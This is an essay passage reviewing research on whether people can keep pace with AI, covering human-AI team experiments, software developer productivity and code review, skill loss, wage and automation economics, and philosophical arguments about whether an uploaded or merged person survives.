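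Chess shows that people can contribute for years after a machine surpasses them, and that their contribution can shift from choosing moves to choosing machines before it disappears. Chess is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because its rules settle what counts as winning, whereas the people running a hospital have to decide what it should achieve and may change their minds. Ciancarini and Pareschi think that people may remain valuable for setting objectives and handling exceptions, even where intervening in individual decisions mostly adds errors. That seems right, but people would be useful because the goals are theirs, which doesn't mean they think as well as the machine. Wiener's problem of a slow controller and a fast machine would also remain.

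### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

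The results depended on the type of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better. The second figure rests on only 34 results and is statistically compatible with no gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers.

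It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample shows the contrast well, because it used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy throughout:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
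| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to trust their own judgment. If this is generally true, keeping pace would be harder, because people would lose the ability to correct AI in a field at about the time it overtook them there. But this is a hypothesis, and most of the experiments used a simple setup in which the AI advised and a person decided. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

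Those experiments mostly predate today's generative AI, which writes text and code and makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, although only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

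The larger shortfall does not show that teamwork is getting worse, since the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies and their margins of error overlap. The newer analysis is also limited because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments must have used models that have since been replaced. Still, with two generations of AI, people have usually done better with its help than without it, but on average the pair has done worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

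### Software developers

Programming is a better test of open-ended work, and AI has changed it quickly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 developers were given 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

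The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI seemed to help developers from the first trial finish about 18 per cent sooner, and new recruits about 4 per cent sooner. Both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers in the first trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed, and people who cannot tell whether AI is speeding them up may also be poor judges of when to rely on it.

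Larger studies find big gains in the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 per cent. But according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, projects increased by only 50 per cent and released software by only 30 per cent. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total use of apps did not rise.

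Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still perform. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that each is a poor replacement for the other. With this elasticity, the standard economic formula for combining two inputs implies that doubling the AI's contribution while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21 per cent, and that an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26 per cent. This calculation gives the two inputs equal weight for illustration. Because people are necessary to such a process but also limit its output, firms have a strong reason to find ways around them. The estimate describes tools in use by early 2026 and will change if AI takes over the remaining steps. The app figures are harder to interpret because people have limited time to use apps, however good the new ones are.

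One of the remaining steps is review, in which another developer normally reads a proposed change before it enters a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. AI came to write about 90 per cent of proposed changes. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If these figures cover the same periods, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

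When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first review to acceptance. The changes were also larger, so reviewers had more to read. The company kept up mainly by letting changes skip human review. That need not be a mistake if automated review catches as many faults as people do, but the number of reviews doesn't show whether it does.

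The same thing may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI authorship received a human review, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 points lower. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the heaviest signs of automation, it was below 30 per cent. Part of that gap predates the tools, since the same group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024. The 8-point gap also disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

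These studies show how much AI helps developers and where people slow the work down. None of them tested an AI system doing the developers' whole job alone, so they cannot show whether developers working with AI do better than AI alone.

### Whether people lose skills they hand over

So far the reviewer's judgment has stayed fixed while the machines improved, but it could get worse if she stopped practising. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting tutor raised them by 127 per cent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot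 scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

The experiment covered four practice sessions at one school and concerned students who failed to learn something new. Experienced workers might keep the skills they already have. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They counted only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

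That is a quick drop of about a fifth. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in which patients had unassisted examinations could explain some of it. A stronger study would withdraw the software from some doctors at random and follow them for longer.

The results with the hinting tutor suggest that the harm depends on how people use the AI. Chess offers a more hopeful case. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these ideas, and afterwards they solved such positions better without help. The sample was very small, and the grandmasters remained much weaker than the program.

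## Wages, education and the economic case for keeping up, 2008 to 2026

People can earn a living without outperforming machines, because pay depends on what a worker adds to a firm's output and on what the firm would have to spend to get the same work done another way. For much of the last century, the standard advice to workers who feared new machinery was to stay in school longer. The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz made the best-known case for that advice in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008).

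### Schooling against technology

In Goldin and Katz's account, new technology raises the demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. The wage gap between graduates and other workers widens when demand grows faster, because employers bid up graduates' wages, and narrows when supply grows faster. The ratio of graduates' wages to other workers' wages grows each year by about (*d* − *s*)/σ, where *d* and *s* are the yearly growth rates of relative demand and relative supply, and σ measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other.

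Goldin and Katz put σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, at about 1.64. From 1960 to 1980, the supply of American graduates relative to other workers grew by about 3.8 per cent a year, relative demand grew about as fast, and the wage gap hardly changed. From 1980 to 2005, demand growth slowed slightly, to about 3.5 per cent a year, but supply growth fell to 2 per cent, so the wage ratio rose by about 0.9 per cent a year. On these figures, the gap widened because the supply of graduates grew more slowly, not because technology raised demand for them faster.

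Nobody can observe demand directly, so Goldin and Katz inferred it from wages and supply. Anything else that raised graduates' pay relative to other workers', such as weaker trade unions, may therefore be counted as an effect of technology. The framework also assumes that new technology keeps making educated workers more valuable. If software took over graduates' own work, their wages would fall towards everyone else's, and the narrowing gap would look as if education had outpaced technology.

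### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) how automation can lower wages. They treat production as a list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. If an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 65 of them, labour receives 65 per cent of income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, labour's share falls to 55 per cent. Total wages then rise only if automation raises output by more than about 18 per cent (65/55 ≈ 1.18). A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, such as a self-service checkout, raises output very little and so tends to lower wages.

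New tasks have the opposite effect. If ten new tasks that only people can do replace ten that machines were doing, labour's share returns to 65 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the four decades after the Second World War, automation reduced demand for American labour by about 0.5 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.7 per cent a year, and new tasks offset only half of that. They inferred these figures from labour's share of income in each industry rather than by counting new tasks.

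New tasks can keep protecting workers only if people are the ones who do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine very old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new task in the 2020s, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine with all those abilities could do the new job as soon as it appeared. Past technologies lacked most of them, so the historical record is weak evidence about this case.

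### The Turing Trap

Engineers could try to build AI that leaves work for people to do. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on imitating people, the goal set by Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. People lose bargaining power when AI copies what they already do, but when it lets them do new things, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the proceeds. The trap is that people who lose economic power also lose the political power to change their position.

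Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less wealth. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited pottery and horse-drawn carts, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the growth since then has come from new goods and services. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots.

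An obvious objection is that firms will choose whichever is cheaper, automation or augmentation. Reese (2022), in *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*, put this to Brynjolfsson, who granted that automation can cut labour costs but said that the big payoff lies elsewhere. His answer is incomplete because the firm may not receive all of that payoff. Suppose that automating a group of jobs would save a firm 60 dollars, while augmenting the same workers would create 100 dollars of new value. If the augmented workers can bargain for half of it, the firm keeps 50 and prefers to automate. Augmentation appeals to Brynjolfsson because it leaves workers with bargaining power, but that power also makes it less attractive to employers.

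He accepts that markets will not strike the right balance on their own, and most of his remedies are for governments to carry out. In 2021, the top American federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, a difference that favours firms with few employees. Firms also train too few people, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Changing taxes and paying for training would change the cost comparison in the example above. That might be enough while the two options cost about the same, but it would do much less if machines became a hundred times cheaper than people.

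The argument also assumes that people remain better than machines at something. Brynjolfsson cites his earlier finding that machine learning could not do all the tasks in any of 950 occupations, but that study dates from 2018. If AI could both invent and make new goods, full automation would no longer leave the ancient Greeks in his example with only pots and carts.

### Who has lost work so far

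By mid-2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

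Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

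The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern fits Brynjolfsson's earlier argument, but he and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, and the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive credit is a poor explanation.

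Other evidence weakens the case that AI is reducing entry-level hiring. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. But firms that are already expanding may hire more people and buy more software, and they may take business from competitors, which then hire fewer people. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people who did not go to college, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that something besides AI has weakened the job market for young workers as a whole. It is weaker evidence about what is causing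 the difference between more and less exposed occupations, which could still be AI.

Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind taught in textbooks and colleges. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If AI is responsible, this pattern weakens the case for advising people to study more. Most people gain practical knowledge in junior jobs. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately and can hope that other firms will train its future experts, but if every firm does this, there will be too few experts.

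### If AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, and walking over rough ground ranks much higher. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. If the complexity of human tasks has no limit, there will always be some that machines can't do, but if it has one, perhaps because the brain is finite, machines will eventually be able to do them all.

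Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the future:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise by about 2% a year, with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks go |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
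| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones slowly | They collapse, then begin to grow again around year 9 |

Wages can collapse even while there are tasks that only people can do, because displaced workers crowd into those tasks. When there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, some have to do work that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's wage to the cost of using a machine for that work. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can initially do 61 per cent of tasks. If that share rises to 80 per cent before anyone builds more machines, their formula gives a 31 per cent rise in output and a 56 per cent fall in wages. Wages are lowest when the share reaches 82 per cent, at about a third of their starting level.

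Building more machines helps the remaining workers by making people scarcer relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In the version of the model where some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's values imply that faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take on 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate wage growth slows, and above 18 per cent a year wages fall to the machines' level and stay there. These thresholds depend on capital earning about 40 per cent a year after wear and tear, so they are not forecasts. More generally, the same technology can raise or lower wages depending on how quickly it arrives.

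This gives workers a reason to favour slower automation. Korinek and Suh find that a government could keep wages growing by limiting automation, but almost all of the economy's potential output would eventually be lost. They also find that wages could recover without such limits if machines automate research as well. Technology may then improve so fast that even workers who earn no more than a machine become richer, unless land, minerals or energy run short.

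Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a gentler conclusion about wages. He assumes that AGI exists and that the economy's total computing power (compute) grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People can go on working, but their work is worth only as much as the compute it saves. Because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

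Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much in total. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two arguments use different baselines. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no compute, and he assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also never fall below what people could produce without any machines. Present-day workers earn far more than that because they have machines to work with, so Restrepo's guarantee would not protect their current pay. People in a separate zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for both. Even if the guarantee held, many individuals could lose because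 it covers only total wages.

### A ceiling on wages

An employer who can rent a machine to do a job will not pay a person more than the machine costs. A person's hourly wage therefore cannot exceed the price of the compute needed to replace an hour of their work. If a machine performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second costs 2 dollars an hour, an illustrative figure, then a person whose work it can replace hour for hour can earn at most 2 dollars an hour.

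| Operations per second needed to match a person | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 2 cents |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 dollars |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 200 dollars |

The range comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He considered estimates between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough. He gave a probability below 10 per cent that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>, the level at which the ceiling would be 2 million dollars. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His figures also assume suitable software and enough memory, and an AI system might use computation far more or less efficiently than a brain does. Restrepo quotes a range of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, which gives 20 to 2,000 dollars. On present evidence,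 the ceiling could be well below the minimum wage or well above a surgeon's pay.

The price is uncertain too, because it depends on how many employers want the machines. Restrepo puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. Matching eight billion brains at 10<sup>15</sup> each would take 8,000 times as much, or about thirteen doublings. Until then, employers trying to replace everyone at once would bid the price far above 2 dollars. The price could fall later. If it halved every two years, a ceiling of 200 dollars would drop to about 6 dollars in a decade. How much that would hurt workers depends on other prices, since 6 dollars would buy a lot if machines had made food and housing very cheap. Physical work would also require robots, which raises the ceiling for plumbers more than for accountants.

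The same calculation shows the economic case for augmentation and its limit. Someone who became able to do twice as much work per hour would double their wage ceiling. But with the price of compute halving every two years, they would have to double their ability again two years later to keep that gain.

### What retraining would be worth

Retraining pays off when the new skill stays scarce long enough for higher wages to cover the cost. A course that costs $20,000 and raises pay by $10,000 a year breaks even after two years, so it loses money if machines can do the new job after eighteen months. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker's training loses all its extra value once machines can do the hardest task that worker can do, and the workers with the most training lose the most.

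Before that point, the best choice depends on what is slowing automation down. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, machines take over each worker's tasks gradually, from the least demanding to the most, and people have time to move to other work. If the constraint is software, a whole occupation can suddenly lose its value, while people whose work nobody can yet automate earn large temporary premiums. Workers would have trouble predicting which occupations will earn those premiums. The hardest tasks for machines may not be ones that people study for, since seeing and walking take a lot of computation but almost everyone learns them in early childhood.

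Goldin and Katz's advice works best if automation is slow or leaves many difficult tasks to people. Under full automation, education might still make life more interesting, but it would have little effect on income unless it made a person's work more expensive to replicate.

### Human service, bottlenecks and ownership

People might still earn good wages where customers prefer a person. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society may reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing. Restrepo doubts the preference is that strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to be cured, but less so for chess, where spectators still follow human champions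 whom any good engine would beat.

The number of jobs in human company, performance and care matters less than how much people spend on them. If everyone always spent a tenth of their income on such work, labour's share of income could not fall below a tenth, and wages would grow as fast as output. Restrepo's result holds only if the share of income spent this way shrinks. Nobody knows whether it would, and even if it did not, a singer or a carer might benefit much more than an accountant who could do neither job.

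Bottlenecks, the steps that only people can perform, can protect those people's wages until firms find a way around them. If AGI is possible, bottlenecks are more likely to delay the fall in labour's share of income than to prevent it.

Ownership is a better answer to the loss of wages because it does not depend on people's skills. If output grew tenfold and a tenth of it were shared equally, each person would receive as much as the average income before the growth. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income from the gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Brynjolfsson worries that people without bargaining power could not protect such payments. He compares them to the compensation promised to workers who lost from free trade, which the winners largely failed to provide. A personal stake in the machines may be harder to take away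 than a yearly payment, though it too depends on a state that enforces property rights. Its value also grows with the machines, so owners would not have to keep improving their own abilities to keep up.

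## Whether a merged or uploaded person survives, 2010 to 2026

Owning a share of the machines might protect people's incomes, but would not let them think at the machines' level. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, argues that people will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, repeats Kurzweil's point that signals travel at about 100 metres per second in the brain and about 300 million metres per second in a computer. An implant could speed up the work it took over, but neurons would still limit the speed of any thinking that depended on them.

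Uploading means moving a person's mind to a computer. Chalmers describes three ways to do it:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record the neurons and connections in it layer by layer. They load the record into a computer model that simulates how the neurons behaved.
- In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place. This happens again and again until no neurons remain. Moravec's robot surgeon worked in much the same way.
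- In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records a living brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves the original unharmed.

Nobody can yet perform any of these procedures on a human being. Even a flawless operation might not help the patient keep pace with the machines. The resulting program might have no experiences, in which case nobody would have kept pace, or it might have experiences but be a different person, who would have kept pace instead of the patient.

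### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Functionalists think a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in the right pattern, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists think consciousness requires living tissue. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either. The evidence is still stronger for neurons, because each person knows from their own experience that a brain can be conscious.

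His better argument uses gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace Dave's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that each respond to every input exactly as the old neuron did. Dave keeps behaving as before. He starts out conscious, so by the time he is all silicon, his consciousness has vanished suddenly, faded away or persisted.

Suppose consciousness vanished when surgeons replaced some large part of the brain. They could have replaced that part in ten smaller steps, and consciousness would either have faded over those steps or vanished at one of them. If it vanished at one, they could have divided that step too. Eventually, either consciousness fades or replacing a single neuron, or something even smaller, makes the difference between a rich inner life and none. Chalmers thinks the second possibility is extremely unlikely.

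If consciousness fades, Dave spends part of the operation with a diminished inner life. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, illustrates this with a basketball game. Halfway through the replacement, the bright red uniforms look pale pink to Dave, and the roar of the crowd has become a distant rumble. Yet his brain is organised as before, so he reports that the red is bright and the crowd is loud, and he appears to believe it. He would be rational but badly wrong about his own current experience. Chalmers finds this implausible as well, which leaves the possibility that consciousness persists at every step, in which case the all-silicon Dave is conscious.

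Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right, but that would not prove that they are. Agar points out that uploads would insist they were conscious, and perhaps convince everyone, whether or not they were.

### How a biological theorist can answer

Mogensen reports an objection by the philosopher Ned Block. Chalmers finds it implausible that experience would fade as a brain's parts are replaced, partly because he sees nothing wrong with a patient halfway through the process, whose parts all work as well as the old ones did. A biological theorist can reply that something is very wrong, because the processes the patient uses to judge his own experience give false results. Insisting that a brain is healthy whenever its parts interact normally assumes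 much of what Chalmers wants to prove.

Mogensen offers another solution, in which experience does not fade. If having a certain experience is the same thing as having a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, as water is H<sub>2</sub>O, then it becomes less and less clear that the pattern still counts as brain activity as silicon replaces neurons. Similarly, it becomes less clear that a man is bald as he grows more hair. Halfway through, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the patient has his original, vivid experience, and it is definitely false that he has a duller one. So he never mistakes pink for red, and replacing a single neuron never suddenly ends his experience.

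This answer requires borderline cases in which there is no fact about whether someone is conscious, and many philosophers, including Chalmers, find that hard to accept. It also requires consciousness to depend on one brain-wide pattern instead of many local ones, an assumption Mogensen regards as the weakest part of his reply. He concludes only that people should be less confident that silicon can be conscious, but that still matters to a patient deciding whether to have the operation.

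The thought experiment also assumes that suitable replacement parts are possible. Godfrey-Smith (2023) treats independence from biological material as a matter of degree, and doubts there is enough of it for experience like ours to exist in many non-biological forms. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle is conditional: if a system has the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. The principle could be true but useless to people who hope to upload if that organisation is possible only in neurons and things very like them. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised a related worry that neurons constantly adapt and so are not fixed components. Chalmers replied that a simulation can include the chemistry that makes them adapt. This would take more detail, but he saw no obstacle that centuries of work could not overcome.

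According to an article by John Danaher for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks that uploads probably would not be conscious. Even a perfect simulation of a rainstorm is not wet, and a simulated brain might likewise lack consciousness. Chalmers accepts the point about rain but observes that a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is more like computing than wetness, mainly because of the gradual-replacement argument. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* gives a precise version of the opposing view, that under the laws of nature nothing can be conscious without having biological states. If that is true, uploading to an ordinary computer permanently ends the person's experience.

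Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that Chalmers's reasoning would show that a singularity has already happened. If computers can run conscious people, there would be many more simulated people than flesh-and-blood ones, so we would probably be simulations made by superintelligent beings. Those beings would be likely to destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that they would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the results, and that simulations nobody watches would pose little danger to them. His reply makes our destruction less likely but doesn't rule out that we are simulated. Someone who shares Godfrey-Smith's doubts can reject that possibility too.

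### BioDave and DigiDave

Suppose the upload is conscious. An exact duplicate of your body would also be conscious and have the same kinds of experience as you, but it would not be you. If somebody shot you dead, you would not survive just because your duplicate did. Having the right organisation is therefore not enough to make an upload the same person as the patient.

Chalmers imagines that technicians upload Dave without harming him. There are now two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and his friends, because BioDave is Dave. This suggests an argument:

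1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

If the argument is sound, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a copy. The reason for premise 2 is that the same thing happens in the computer whether or not Dave's body is destroyed. Destroying a body in the next room does not seem to turn a copy into the original.

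Someone could reject premise 2 by holding that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, so DigiDave would be Dave only when BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happens to somebody else. Someone could instead reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they are the same person, which is hard to believe when they may already be having quite different thoughts.

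Chalmers thinks the best reply for an optimist comes from Derek Parfit, who discussed a person whose two brain hemispheres end up working in separate bodies. Parfit thought the original person is not identical to either resulting person but has a relation to both that matters as much as identity. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. This reply accepts that, strictly speaking, DigiDave is not Dave, but denies that this is bad news, and it leaves open which of the two would own Dave's house.

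Chalmers then argues for the opposite conclusion. In his example, technicians replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. Replacing 1 per cent does not seem to turn him into somebody else, so he is still Dave after one month, the same person after two months as after one, and so on until his brain is all silicon. If he survives when this takes years, it is hard to see why he should not survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. Instant uploading is the limit of this series, so he should survive that too.

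A pessimist might say that Dave dies by degrees during gradual uploading, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain may be killing everyone by degrees too. Chalmers thinks it is better to resist the last step, from gradual to instant uploading. A ship may remain the same ship while its owners replace every plank, even within a few days, but building a replica from scratch arguably produces a new ship. Similarly, a person may survive the move from brain to computer because of the intermediate stages, which instant uploading lacks.

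The two arguments cannot both be sound, and Chalmers does not know which one fails. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having his brain destroyed. He is reasonably confident about the gradual method and would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow body. Zimmer (2011), in *Brain Cuttings*, reports a more relaxed talk in which Chalmers considered people who die before anyone uploads them. He suggested that waking each morning may be a bit like the start of a new person, and that if this is good enough for ordinary survival, being reconstructed later would be too. He has said his own strategy is to write about AI in the hope that his successors will rebuild him to prove him wrong.

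In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built a duplicate from new matter, while 31 per cent thought that you would die. In the 2020 edition, respondents were asked about uploading, and about 27 per cent answered survival and 54 per cent death. Philosophers' opinions can't establish whether a person would survive, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

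Chalmers has also considered that there may be no deep fact about whether a person survives. A person now would simply have various connections to various later people, and would care about some of these connections more than others. Prinz appears to hold a version of this view. If people came to care about their uploads as they now care about their future selves, uploading would be as good as ordinary survival. Chalmers thinks a more extreme version is more consistent, in which nobody has a special reason to care about their own future, though he finds that he cannot stop caring about his.

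### Schneider on merging

Susan Schneider, who co-wrote a commentary on Chalmers's paper with Joseph Corabi, made a fuller case against merging with AI in *Artificial You* (2019). She argues against the idea that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever the pattern does. Two computers could run a person's pattern at once, but they could not both be that person. If defenders of the idea add that the pattern must follow a continuous path through space and time, then the person would not survive destructive uploading, because the pattern jumps from the brain to a computer elsewhere.

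Corabi and Schneider had already argued that objects do not jump in this way. Chalmers answered that some do. Yale University once moved to another town, and a decree could have moved it without its passing through the places in between. The example refutes a rule about all objects, but it is less convincing about people, because a university's location is largely a matter of convention and no decree could determine whether Dave is still alive. Chalmers has a better answer for gradual uploading, in which the new parts stay connected to the working brain throughout, so nothing jumps.

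Schneider's argument also applies to people who never upload, because enhancement is meant to change the pattern that a copy would at least start with. Someone who kept adding AI components to match the latest machines might at some point cease to exist, even though the resulting being would sincerely deny it. Schneider thinks nobody has found a principled way to say how much change a person can survive. She therefore advises caution and is more comfortable with gradual biological enhancements that resemble the changes that occur in normal learning.

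She also proposed a test for consciousness in which surgeons temporarily replace part of a person's brain with a chip and ask the person whether any experience has gone missing. Agar had earlier considered a similar case, an implant that takes over mental arithmetic. Asked for five times five, the patient would say 25 and feel nothing odd, whether the implant was thinking or merely delivering answers. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel argue more generally that people who doubt that chips can support consciousness should, for the same reason, doubt what a person with chips in their brain reports about it. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) adapts this objection to Chalmers's thought experiment.

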